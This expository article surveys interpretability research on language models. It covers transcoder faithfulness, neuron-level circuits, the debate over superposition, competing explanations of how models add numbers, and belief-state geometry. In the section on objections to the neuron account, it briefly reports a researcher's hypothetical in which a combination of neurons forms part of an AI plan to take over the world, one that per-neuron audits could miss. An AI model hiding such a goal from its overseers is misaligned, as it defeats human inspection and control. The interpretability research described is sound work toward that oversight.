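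The exact match between the local replacement and the original is not evidence for the graph, because the error terms guarantee it. Suppose an MLP block adds 10 to a score. A good transcoder estimates 9 and gets an error term of 1, while a useless one estimates 0 and gets an error term of 10. Both replacements add 10, and their outputs differ only when something changes. If a change in the input doubles the block's contribution to 20, the first replacement might give 18 + 1 = 19, but the second still gives 10, because the error terms are constants with no incoming edges.

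A graph of the replacement model is therefore evidence about the original only if both models respond to changes in the same way, a property that Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. They test it by pushing the original model's activations along a feature's direction and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. Qualitative agreement is a modest standard, because a graph can get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. They compare the local replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. A large push may also change where the attention heads attend, which the graph cannot predict.

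### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit made of neurons needs no error terms, because the model itself computes with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that two choices in earlier comparisons caused much of the apparent difference in size between neuron circuits and circuits made of other units. This weakens the usual objection that a neuron circuit would be far too large.

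Earlier studies treated the entries of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream as "neurons", although each entry mixes contributions from all the block's neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, just before the final matrix mixes them, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They think this is because the block's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training, but not with entries of the output vector.

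They also used RelP for attribution instead of integrated gradients, the common choice. Integrated gradients estimates a neuron's effect from gradients at several points between two activation values, which in their case took ten backward passes through the model. RelP replaces the non-linear operations with linear approximations and needs only one pass. They use the approximation only to rank the neurons, and evaluate the resulting circuit in the original model.

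The task was subject-verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B should, for example, prefer "like" to "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". The team ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the circuits on 40 other pairs, replacing every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation. On average across four versions of the task, circuits of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits of about 200 SAE features for the MLP outputs did no better. The neuron count includes a neuron once for each token position where the circuit uses it, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

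This is good evidence that small circuits do not require learned features, at least for agreement. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because if a model spread one "plural subject" feature over 200 neurons and used each neuron for other things too, the same search would find those 200 neurons. The circuit also leaves out the attention heads, which keep running, whereas the IOI circuit covered heads and left out the MLP blocks.

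A second task gives more direct evidence about what the neurons mean. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first work out that the state is Texas and then that its capital is Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study such questions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues obtained similar results using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small sets of neurons that carry out separate steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

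### Neurons with one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much broader claim that most neurons are understandable by themselves and that superposition was the wrong explanation for those that seemed not to be. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which presented the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture of unrelated things.

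Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes push its activation the other way. These additional predictions give the reinterpretation some support beyond the examples it was meant to explain. It is less obvious how V shapes would account for cat legs, which *Zoom In* also listed. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

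*Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

The essay proposes recursive generalization instead of superposition. A neuron learns to respond to one thing, then to things related to it, then to things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result could easily mistake it for an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron, described in a passage of the essay quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated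 the Bengali, they turned out to contain "pr" words too.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that has one job when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and how broadly one defines a job.

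A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. That figure can't be compared directly with the 90%, because the model, the tools and the standard all changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. This comparison is fairer because the model is the same, though the tools and the standard still differ.

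*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, tested the claim more carefully. It named three results that would have counted against neurons. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, no short description might cover the things they respond to strongly, or no description might predict when they fire. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had one causally dominant role, though the team accepts that some are genuinely polysemantic.

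Given a neuron's description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which is easy to rule out for a neuron with a narrow meaning. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing an ablated neuron's values with the simulated ones reversed 73% of the restorable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a neuron does when it fires strongly, but leave out a noticeable part.

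Anthropic published similar findings two weeks later. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also for the Gospel writer John. It adds "John" in both cases, so it seems polysemantic only when judged by what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts involved many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

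### Objections to the neuron account

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the transcoders paper, found Cammarata's essay interesting but unconvincing, according to IBTimes UK. He thought it defined "a single meaning" too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. This is a serious worry because any two concepts have something in common if one looks long enough, so a search for a unifying description will nearly always succeed.

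Cammarata's essay concedes that the percentages depend on where one draws the line, but argues that why two things share a neuron matters more. Tigges and colleagues partly answer the objection by defining a neuron's roles by the components that drive it and read from it. Two inputs then count as one role when the model handles them alike, even if a person would not group them. Using a description to predict new activations is also a better safeguard than finding a theme in activations already seen.

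Nanda's other objection is that an account of individual neurons could be incomplete, because understanding each neuron would not reveal what a combination of them does. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The neuron results don't rule this out, and a rare combination could most easily go unnoticed among the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed.

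But many uses do not need a complete account. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined how many neurons one would have to understand by applying the 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same analysis puts the share in Goodfire's test model at about 18%, not 7.8%, because Tigges and colleagues had left untouched an extra expert that processes every token.

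These figures are compatible with an agreement circuit of 200 neurons, because that circuit only has to favour one of two verb forms. But they suggest that clean neurons would not make a whole prediction easy to read.

### Where the predictions conflict

The strong versions of the two accounts disagree on points that experiments can test.

| | Superposition | One main job per neuron |
|---|---|---|
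| Concepts that share a neuron | Unrelated, with different groupings in another training run | Related, with similar groupings in another run |
| How later layers read a concept | From a combination of neurons that each also serve unrelated concepts | From neurons whose own main job is that concept or a close relative |
| Effect of making the network smaller | More unrelated concepts per neuron | Broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car |
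| Size of circuits at equal faithfulness | Far fewer learned features than neurons | About as many neurons as learned features |

On the third point, Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had broader neurons, but not more mixed ones. In the original architecture, the least readable neurons had come to respond to neighbouring concepts as well during training. This is good evidence about image models of that type, but a language model has to store far more rare facts, and superposition does the least harm when features are rare.

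The agreement circuits support the neuron account on the fourth point, and Arora and colleagues report further support from two Gemma 2 models with a different set of SAEs. But agreement is only one simple grammatical task. Researchers could test the first point by training the same language model from several random starting points and checking whether the same pairs of concepts keep ending up together. This would address Nanda's complaint about loose definitions better than another audit, because nobody would have to judge whether two concepts are similar. Recurring pairs would be very hard to explain if the groupings were arbitrary.

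On an intermediate view, a model might use single neurons for common concepts and combinations of neurons for rare ones. Finding some polysemantic neurons would then refute only the claim that superposition never happens, and finding many neurons that each represent one concept would refute only the claim that it happens everywhere.

### Models trained to be sparse

Researchers can train a model to have clean parts instead of looking for them in an existing one. OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025) does this by making most of the model's weights zero, so each part reads from and writes to only a few others. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) describe the resulting circuits as compact and open to inspection, but their own method limits how many neurons can be active at once.

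The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations pass anything on. For 100 random neurons, a language model described each one based on the text that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing.

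The model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" at a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of that probability when all other neurons are set to zero. Some of the 11 respond to the last few words, others to a character's hunger or to a named character, and the later ones promote verbs, including "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a large negative value made "eat" much less likely and raised the probability of unrelated verbs such as "spin". Removing all 11 neurons still left 20% of the original probability, so the model can also reach the answer through other neurons. Of 15 other predictions, 14 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the original probability, with a median size of 12 neurons.

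The design partly accounts for this. With eight active neurons in each of five layers, a ten-word prompt produces only about 400 neuron activations that a circuit could include. The sparse model also needs eight times as many neurons as the dense one to predict equally well. It shows that a language model can work through small, readable circuits, but a model trained without this constraint may work differently.

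To connect the sparse and dense models, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP block to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, much as superposition predicts. However, the dense block had to reproduce features that had developed in a network with more room. A dense model trained from scratch could learn fewer, broader features instead, which is what Cammarata says small networks do. The dense models' low readability scores don't settle the matter either, because a small language model wrote the descriptions from the examples that activated each neuron most strongly, and Cammarata attributes earlier low scores to weak tools.

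The sparse model is more useful for testing the methods that researchers use on dense models, because its true parts are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on its third layer, giving both the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They then matched each neuron's output vector to the most similar learned vector. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. This supports Anthropic's choice of transcoders for attribution graphs, but neither method fully recovered the parts, even in a model built to suit it. On an ordinary model, researchers don't know the right number of features in advance.

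## Four explanations of how models add numbers

Addition is a useful test case because the right answer is always known, and several groups have given different explanations of how models add, often for the same models. Suppose a model has to complete "36+59=". The open models in this research represent each whole number up to at least 360 as a single token, so they must produce "95" in one step, without writing down a carry.

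The groups that studied open models agree that a few attention heads copy the two numbers to the last position, where MLP blocks in the middle and later layers compute the sum. They disagree about how the MLP blocks do this.

### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than with a general method or memorised answers. Each rule is a neuron that responds to some pattern in the numbers, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. Many of these neurons directly raise the logits of the answers that fit their pattern.

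In an invented example, a model adds 36 and 59 using three neurons. One responds to sums in the nineties and adds 2 to the logit of every number from 90 to 99. Another responds to sums that are multiples of five and adds 2 to the logit of every multiple of five. The third responds to odd sums and adds 1 to the logit of every odd number. The logit of 95 rises by 5, 90 by 4, and 85 and 93 by 3 each. The model answers 95 because its logit is highest, although no single neuron computed the sum.

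Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic arithmetic operations. In Llama 3 8B, a circuit of a few heads and most of the MLP blocks had a faithfulness of 0.96 when the researchers replaced every other component's output with its average. The score uses the right answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit, not the share of sums answered correctly, so a circuit can score well even if it sometimes ranks a wrong number slightly above the right one.

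The team then patched individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. This is 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation. A program compared the prompts that activated each neuron most strongly with the prompts that each rule should cover, and assigned the neuron to a rule if the overlap was more than 60%. It found a rule for 91% of the neurons. The threshold is fairly lenient, since a neuron can pass even if it often responds to sums outside its rule.

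Two kinds of knockout support the account. When the team zeroed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. Zeroing some of the neurons for the rules that apply to a given prompt also did far more damage than zeroing the same number of neurons for other rules. So the rules help predict which neurons a particular sum depends on.

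They are less useful for predicting which sums the model gets wrong. The team expected the model to fail where too few rules apply, but the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the failures, but this is close to restating that the model got them wrong.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J in detail and checked the main results in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their account, the residual vector at a number $a$ is approximately

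$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^{\top}$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the plain $a$ places it on a line. A circle and a line together make a helix. With four circles there are nine quantities in all.

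To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle, as if turning the hand of a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name that comes from earlier work on small networks. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What the total implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
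| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | The last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

The last row already gives the answer, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle of period 2, neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by running GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and replacing the residual vector at that number with the helix fitted for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original sum's answer by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 increase produced by the real vector. The top nine principal components, a general-purpose summary of the same size, produced 74% of that increase, and a polynomial fit produced 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the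 formula cannot fit just any arrangement of the numbers.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. When the team replaced the inputs to those neurons with values from a trigonometric formula, the model performed about 75% as well as with the real inputs.

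The missing step is the addition itself. Adding two angles requires something like the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

which multiplies a property of one number by a property of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks do this, but they could not find the computation. They showed that the two helices go in and the helix for the sum comes out, which is weaker than showing a rotation. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the general-purpose summary beat the helix, so the models must store something about numbers that the formula leaves out.

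### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's interpretability team studied this exact sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, using attribution graphs, which trace the influence of transcoder features on a single prompt. The graph contains parallel paths, one of which estimates the size of the sum by combining "about 30" with "about 59" to get roughly 92. Further features make this estimate somewhat more precise. Another path deals only with last digits, and includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Together the paths determine the answer, because 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

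The team calls the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised table of digit sums. There is a mathematical reason to expect such an intermediate step. The input to a transcoder feature is a weighted sum, so the two numbers contribute to it separately. If $f(x, y)$ is the feature's input for $x + y$, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature is active when its input is positive, and each of the two numbers contributes separately to that input. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two problems have a positive total. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so it must also be active for at least one of them. So no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The same limit applies to GPT-J's neurons, but not to neurons in Llama models, which multiply two weighted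 sums.

The team tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual value. Reversing the features for the final 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the rough size mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features shut down the other path but did not affect the last digit. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate. It is harder to explain why the model answered 98 in particular. Adding 9 to itself would produce the final 8, but by the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, and it answered 91.

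The lookup-table feature also works outside explicit arithmetic. It was active when the model was predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the model had to add 36 and 59. When the team swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

The team did not report what share of the model's addition these paths account for. Its transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and the graph does not show how attention selects the numbers to add.

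### An addition module in Llama

The newest explanation comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked what month is six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The model does this even though it represents the months as a circle and might have moved halfway round it instead. It uses the same machinery for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

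The model's accuracy is evidence against a simple rotation around a circle of months, where the step from December to January is the same as any other. The model is always right when the sum is at most 12, as in three months after June, but only 55% accurate when the answer wraps past December.

Feucht and colleagues used training to find a small subspace of the residual stream that holds the sum, then copied its contents from one kind of prompt to another. Copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14 or 114 more than 60% of the time, and never a month. When the model got a month question wrong, the copied value still gave the right sum in 63% of cases, so many calendar errors come from converting the sum back into a month.

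The addition happens in the MLP block of layer 18. The team found 28 neurons there that write to the subspace for the sum (0.2% of the layer). The table gives the model's accuracy, with calendar questions limited to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the layer set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
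| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |

These results are striking for so few neurons, but the last column covers only layer 18. The other 31 layers ran normally, so the 28 neurons account for most of what layer 18 contributes. Other layers still have to prepare the numbers and read out the answer.

The neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group adds remainders for its own period. For 36 + 59, the group with period 20 must combine the remainders 16 and 19 into 15, and the group with period 50 must combine 36 and 9 into 45. The outputs of the neurons in a group add up to an arrow that points to the right place on that group's circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account of the same work, describes this as solving smaller problems in parallel.

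This partly fills the gap in the Clock algorithm. A Llama neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. On questions about hours, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of hours to add, which gives the kind of product that the trigonometric identity requires. The evidence is weakest for plain sums, the task the module is named after, because there both readings in every neuron respond to both numbers.

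The team also tried to change answers by moving the model's activations around the circles. This worked on average, but only after they made the circles ten times larger than normal, and it largely failed on some prompts, such as three months after January. Goodfire presents this steering as proof that the model computes with the circles, but admits in a note that the story is "compelling, but incomplete". The knockouts and the copying between tasks are better evidence because they do not rely on such exaggerated values.

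The team acknowledges that it does not understand how the model numbers weekdays. Copying from weekday questions into sums gave answers that were consistently 4 too high, so in those experiments the team assumed that the model numbers Monday as 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The team chose both numberings after seeing the results. The neuron knockouts do not depend on any numbering, so they still support the claim that weekdays use the module, but the claim that the model adds ordinary day numbers has little support.

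All six periods divide 100, so numbers that differ by 100, such as 14 and 114, occupy the same position on every circle. This would explain why the copied sum sometimes came out 100 too high. But Llama 3.1 8B gets 97% of sums right when both numbers can be as large as 100, so it must track the hundreds in some other way. The helix has a line that could do this, and the bag of heuristics has neurons for ranges such as 150 to 180.

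### Which explanations conflict

The bag of heuristics and the trigonometric account probably draw at least some of their evidence from the same neurons, although they sound incompatible, especially in the papers' titles. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron that responds when the sum is a multiple of five is a heuristic in the first account and a component with period 5 in the second. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but argue that these are only part of a larger mechanism. Comparing the two lists of neurons in GPT-J would show how large a part they are.

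The bag and Clock accounts differ mainly in how they say the neurons are organised. In a bag, unrelated rules each add support for certain answers, whereas in a Clock, neurons with the same period must be coordinated so that together they point to the right angle. The 28 neurons in Llama favour coordination, because each group writes to its own circle and the groups' directions hardly overlap. A sharper test would be to remove one of the six neurons with period 5. Its output is a known vector, so the coordinated account predicts how far the angle will shift and which wrong remainder will gain support. The bag account predicts only that the sums matching that neuron's pattern will lose support.

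Anthropic's team considers its graph broadly consistent with both accounts. The graph contains heuristics like those that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and its last-digit and rough-size paths play much the same role as the small and large circles. It has more structure than an unordered bag of heuristics, because features for individual numbers feed the lookup table, which feeds features for the sum.

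The lookup table and the rotation still conflict, because a table of last digits needs a separate entry for each pair, while a rotation handles every pair in the same way. The team trained its transcoders to describe each activation with only a few features, which could split one smooth rotation into many table entries, and it concedes that its features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. But some of its important features, such as one for answers that begin with 9, do not fit a description in terms of periods. Each account could also be right about its own model, since the evidence for the table comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the best evidence for the circles comes from Llama.

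The two circle accounts conflict the least. Both cover Llama 3.1 8B, and the 28 neurons could plausibly perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The main difference is that the helix includes a line and the module does not.

### Errors, longer numbers and damage

The explanations are easier to tell apart by their predictions than by their vocabulary. Some of these predictions are implied by the accounts rather than stated outright.

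| | Likely wrong answers to 36 + 59 | Numbers larger than those in training | Loss of one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Numbers that satisfy most of the same rules, such as 90 | Failure where no rule covers the range | Damage only to sums that match the lost rule |
| Circles (helix or module) | 85 or 105 if the large circle is imprecise, 94 or 96 if the small ones are | Last digit still right, larger digits unreliable | Damage to all sums, in a way that depends on the lost period |
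| Parallel paths | Right last digit with the wrong size, or the reverse | Last digit still right, size estimate too rough | Damage only to sums with the lost pair of digits |

Errors do little to distinguish the accounts. An answer of 85 fits all three because it has the right last digit and is odd. Such errors count against the idea that models represent numbers on a single linear scale, since errors should then usually be close to the right answer. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) makes this argument about Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It found a separate circular representation for each digit of a number, and shifting one digit halfway round its circle often changed the number by the expected amount.

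Damaging the model is more informative. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as the circle account predicts. The bag of heuristics can accommodate this result, since "the sum is odd" is also a rule, but it would not have predicted that removing two neurons in one layer would be enough. A table and a rotation can accommodate Anthropic's answer of 98 equally easily. To distinguish them, it would be useful to remove the entry for 6 and 9 and check whether the model also gets worse at adding numbers ending in 5 and 9.

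None of the four explanations is complete for longer numbers. The experiments used numbers that fit into one token, mostly below 100. A model that splits a longer number into several tokens also has to pass carries between them. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan studied multi-digit addition in Llama 3 8B Instruct and could read digit sums and carries from the middle layers, before the digits of the result became readable in deeper ones. This suggests something closer to the method taught in school, but being able to read a carry from the activations does not show that the model uses it. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that models that store each digit as its own token may work differently, because pencil-and-paper methods depend on separate digits.

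### The claim that heuristics are all there is

Some people argue that everything a language model does, including arithmetic, comes from a stack of heuristics. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong argued that a version of this may be true. It defined a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function that the model learned from its training data. In its account, each layer has several heuristics, and later layers use their outputs.

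A large enough bag of heuristics can imitate any algorithm. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so 10,000 rules of the form "if the numbers are 36 and 59, answer 95" would get them all right. The Clock algorithm could also count as a bag of heuristics, with one rule for each neuron. If every possible mechanism counts, no experiment on addition could refute the claim that a model uses a bag of heuristics.

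The post conceded that the general idea is hard to falsify, but argued that it leads to a more testable claim, that people will be able to understand a model once they have broken it down into heuristics. A commenter replied that this does not follow, since someone can easily understand a logic gate without understanding a computer made of billions of them. The author expected that people would rarely need to understand that many heuristics at once, and that automated tools would help. The author also thought the general idea was useful because it gives researchers a reason to study individual heuristics and circuits instead of concentrating on features.

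The commenter then suggested ways to turn the intuition into a falsifiable hypothesis. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five others and influence fewer than five, pass on no more than 30 bits of information, or have fewer than five different uses across the training data. The author agreed that such limits would make the claim stronger, but preferred to do more experiments before committing to any. The commenter worried that without them, nobody would discover the idea's value if it is true or reject it if it is false.

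The research on addition supports the commenter. Llama uses the 28 neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours, and Anthropic's lookup-table feature appears in citations and astronomical tables. Someone who proposes a limit on the number of uses has to decide whether these are many uses or one use, adding, in many settings. The limit already looks too strict if they are many, and if they are one, the heuristic is a general-purpose adder, which is hard to distinguish from an algorithm.

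A transformer can learn an algorithm when its training requires one. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small model to add six-digit numbers and worked out the algorithms it had learned. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the copied circuits for both operations. This refutes the claim that transformers can only learn heuristics, but training on arithmetic alone favors a general method much more than training on ordinary text does.

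## Computation as geometry

One can describe the circles in the addition research without mentioning neurons. A number is a point on a circle, and adding to it turns the point through an angle. The geometric account treats this as the right way to explain language models in general. All the activations at one place in a model form a single point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The points that occur in practice trace a shape, and the model computes by moving or transforming them. On this account, it matters much less which heads or neurons do this.

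### Connected cells or population states

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about the brain. In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer named the two sides after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the connections between nerve cells, and John Hopfield, who showed how a network could compute through the joint activity of its units.

In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a field of moving dots and decides their main direction. In a Sherringtonian explanation, cells sensitive to motion send signals to other cells, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many cells in the second group do not add up evidence individually, although their combined activity does. In a Hopfieldian explanation, the state of the whole population moves through a space in which one axis represents the evidence and another represents the choice.

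Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians agree that cells and populations exist, but disagree about which is the main explanation of a computation. A Sherringtonian can treat the population's path as a result of the wiring, while a Hopfieldian can treat the wiring as one way of producing that path. Finding a circuit or a shape therefore refutes neither view.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that much of neuroscience has moved from studying circuits to studying representational spaces. It describes a similar shift in AI towards representation engineering, which works with patterns across a model's activations instead of with its parts. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests that the two accounts may not conflict, because local connections can produce distributed activity when signals take many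 multi-step routes. That would explain where a distributed pattern comes from, but researchers would still have to test which description predicts more.

### Belief-state geometry

The most precise geometric predictions come from a theory of what any good predictor must track. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens.

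Their simplest example emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states: S0 (about to emit 0), S1 (about to emit 1) and SR (about to emit a random digit). One matrix for each token gives the probability of emitting that token while moving from the state in the row to the state in the column, in the order S0, S1, SR:

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

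An observer who knows these matrices but not the current state can hold a belief η, a list of three probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after token *x*:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator just makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the observer starts with no information and sees a 1. Then

$$\left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right) T^{(1)} = \left(\tfrac16, 0, \tfrac13\right)$$

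and dividing by the total, ½, gives (⅓, 0, ⅔). If the next token is 0,

$$\left(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac23\right) T^{(0)} = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0\right)$$

and dividing by ⅔ gives (½, ½, 0).

| Tokens seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. This observer starts in the centre, moves to one edge and then to the middle of another. The first and last beliefs give the same odds for the next token but not for the one after it. If a 0 comes next, an observer who has seen 1, 0 can be sure that a 1 will follow, while one who had seen no earlier tokens would give it only a two-thirds chance. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this difference.

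For a process called Mess3, which also has three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal, an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues computed the fractal from the matrices, then looked for it in the 64-dimensional residual stream of a trained transformer. They used linear regression to find the best map from an activation vector *a* to the correct belief *b*:

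$$b \approx Wa + c$$

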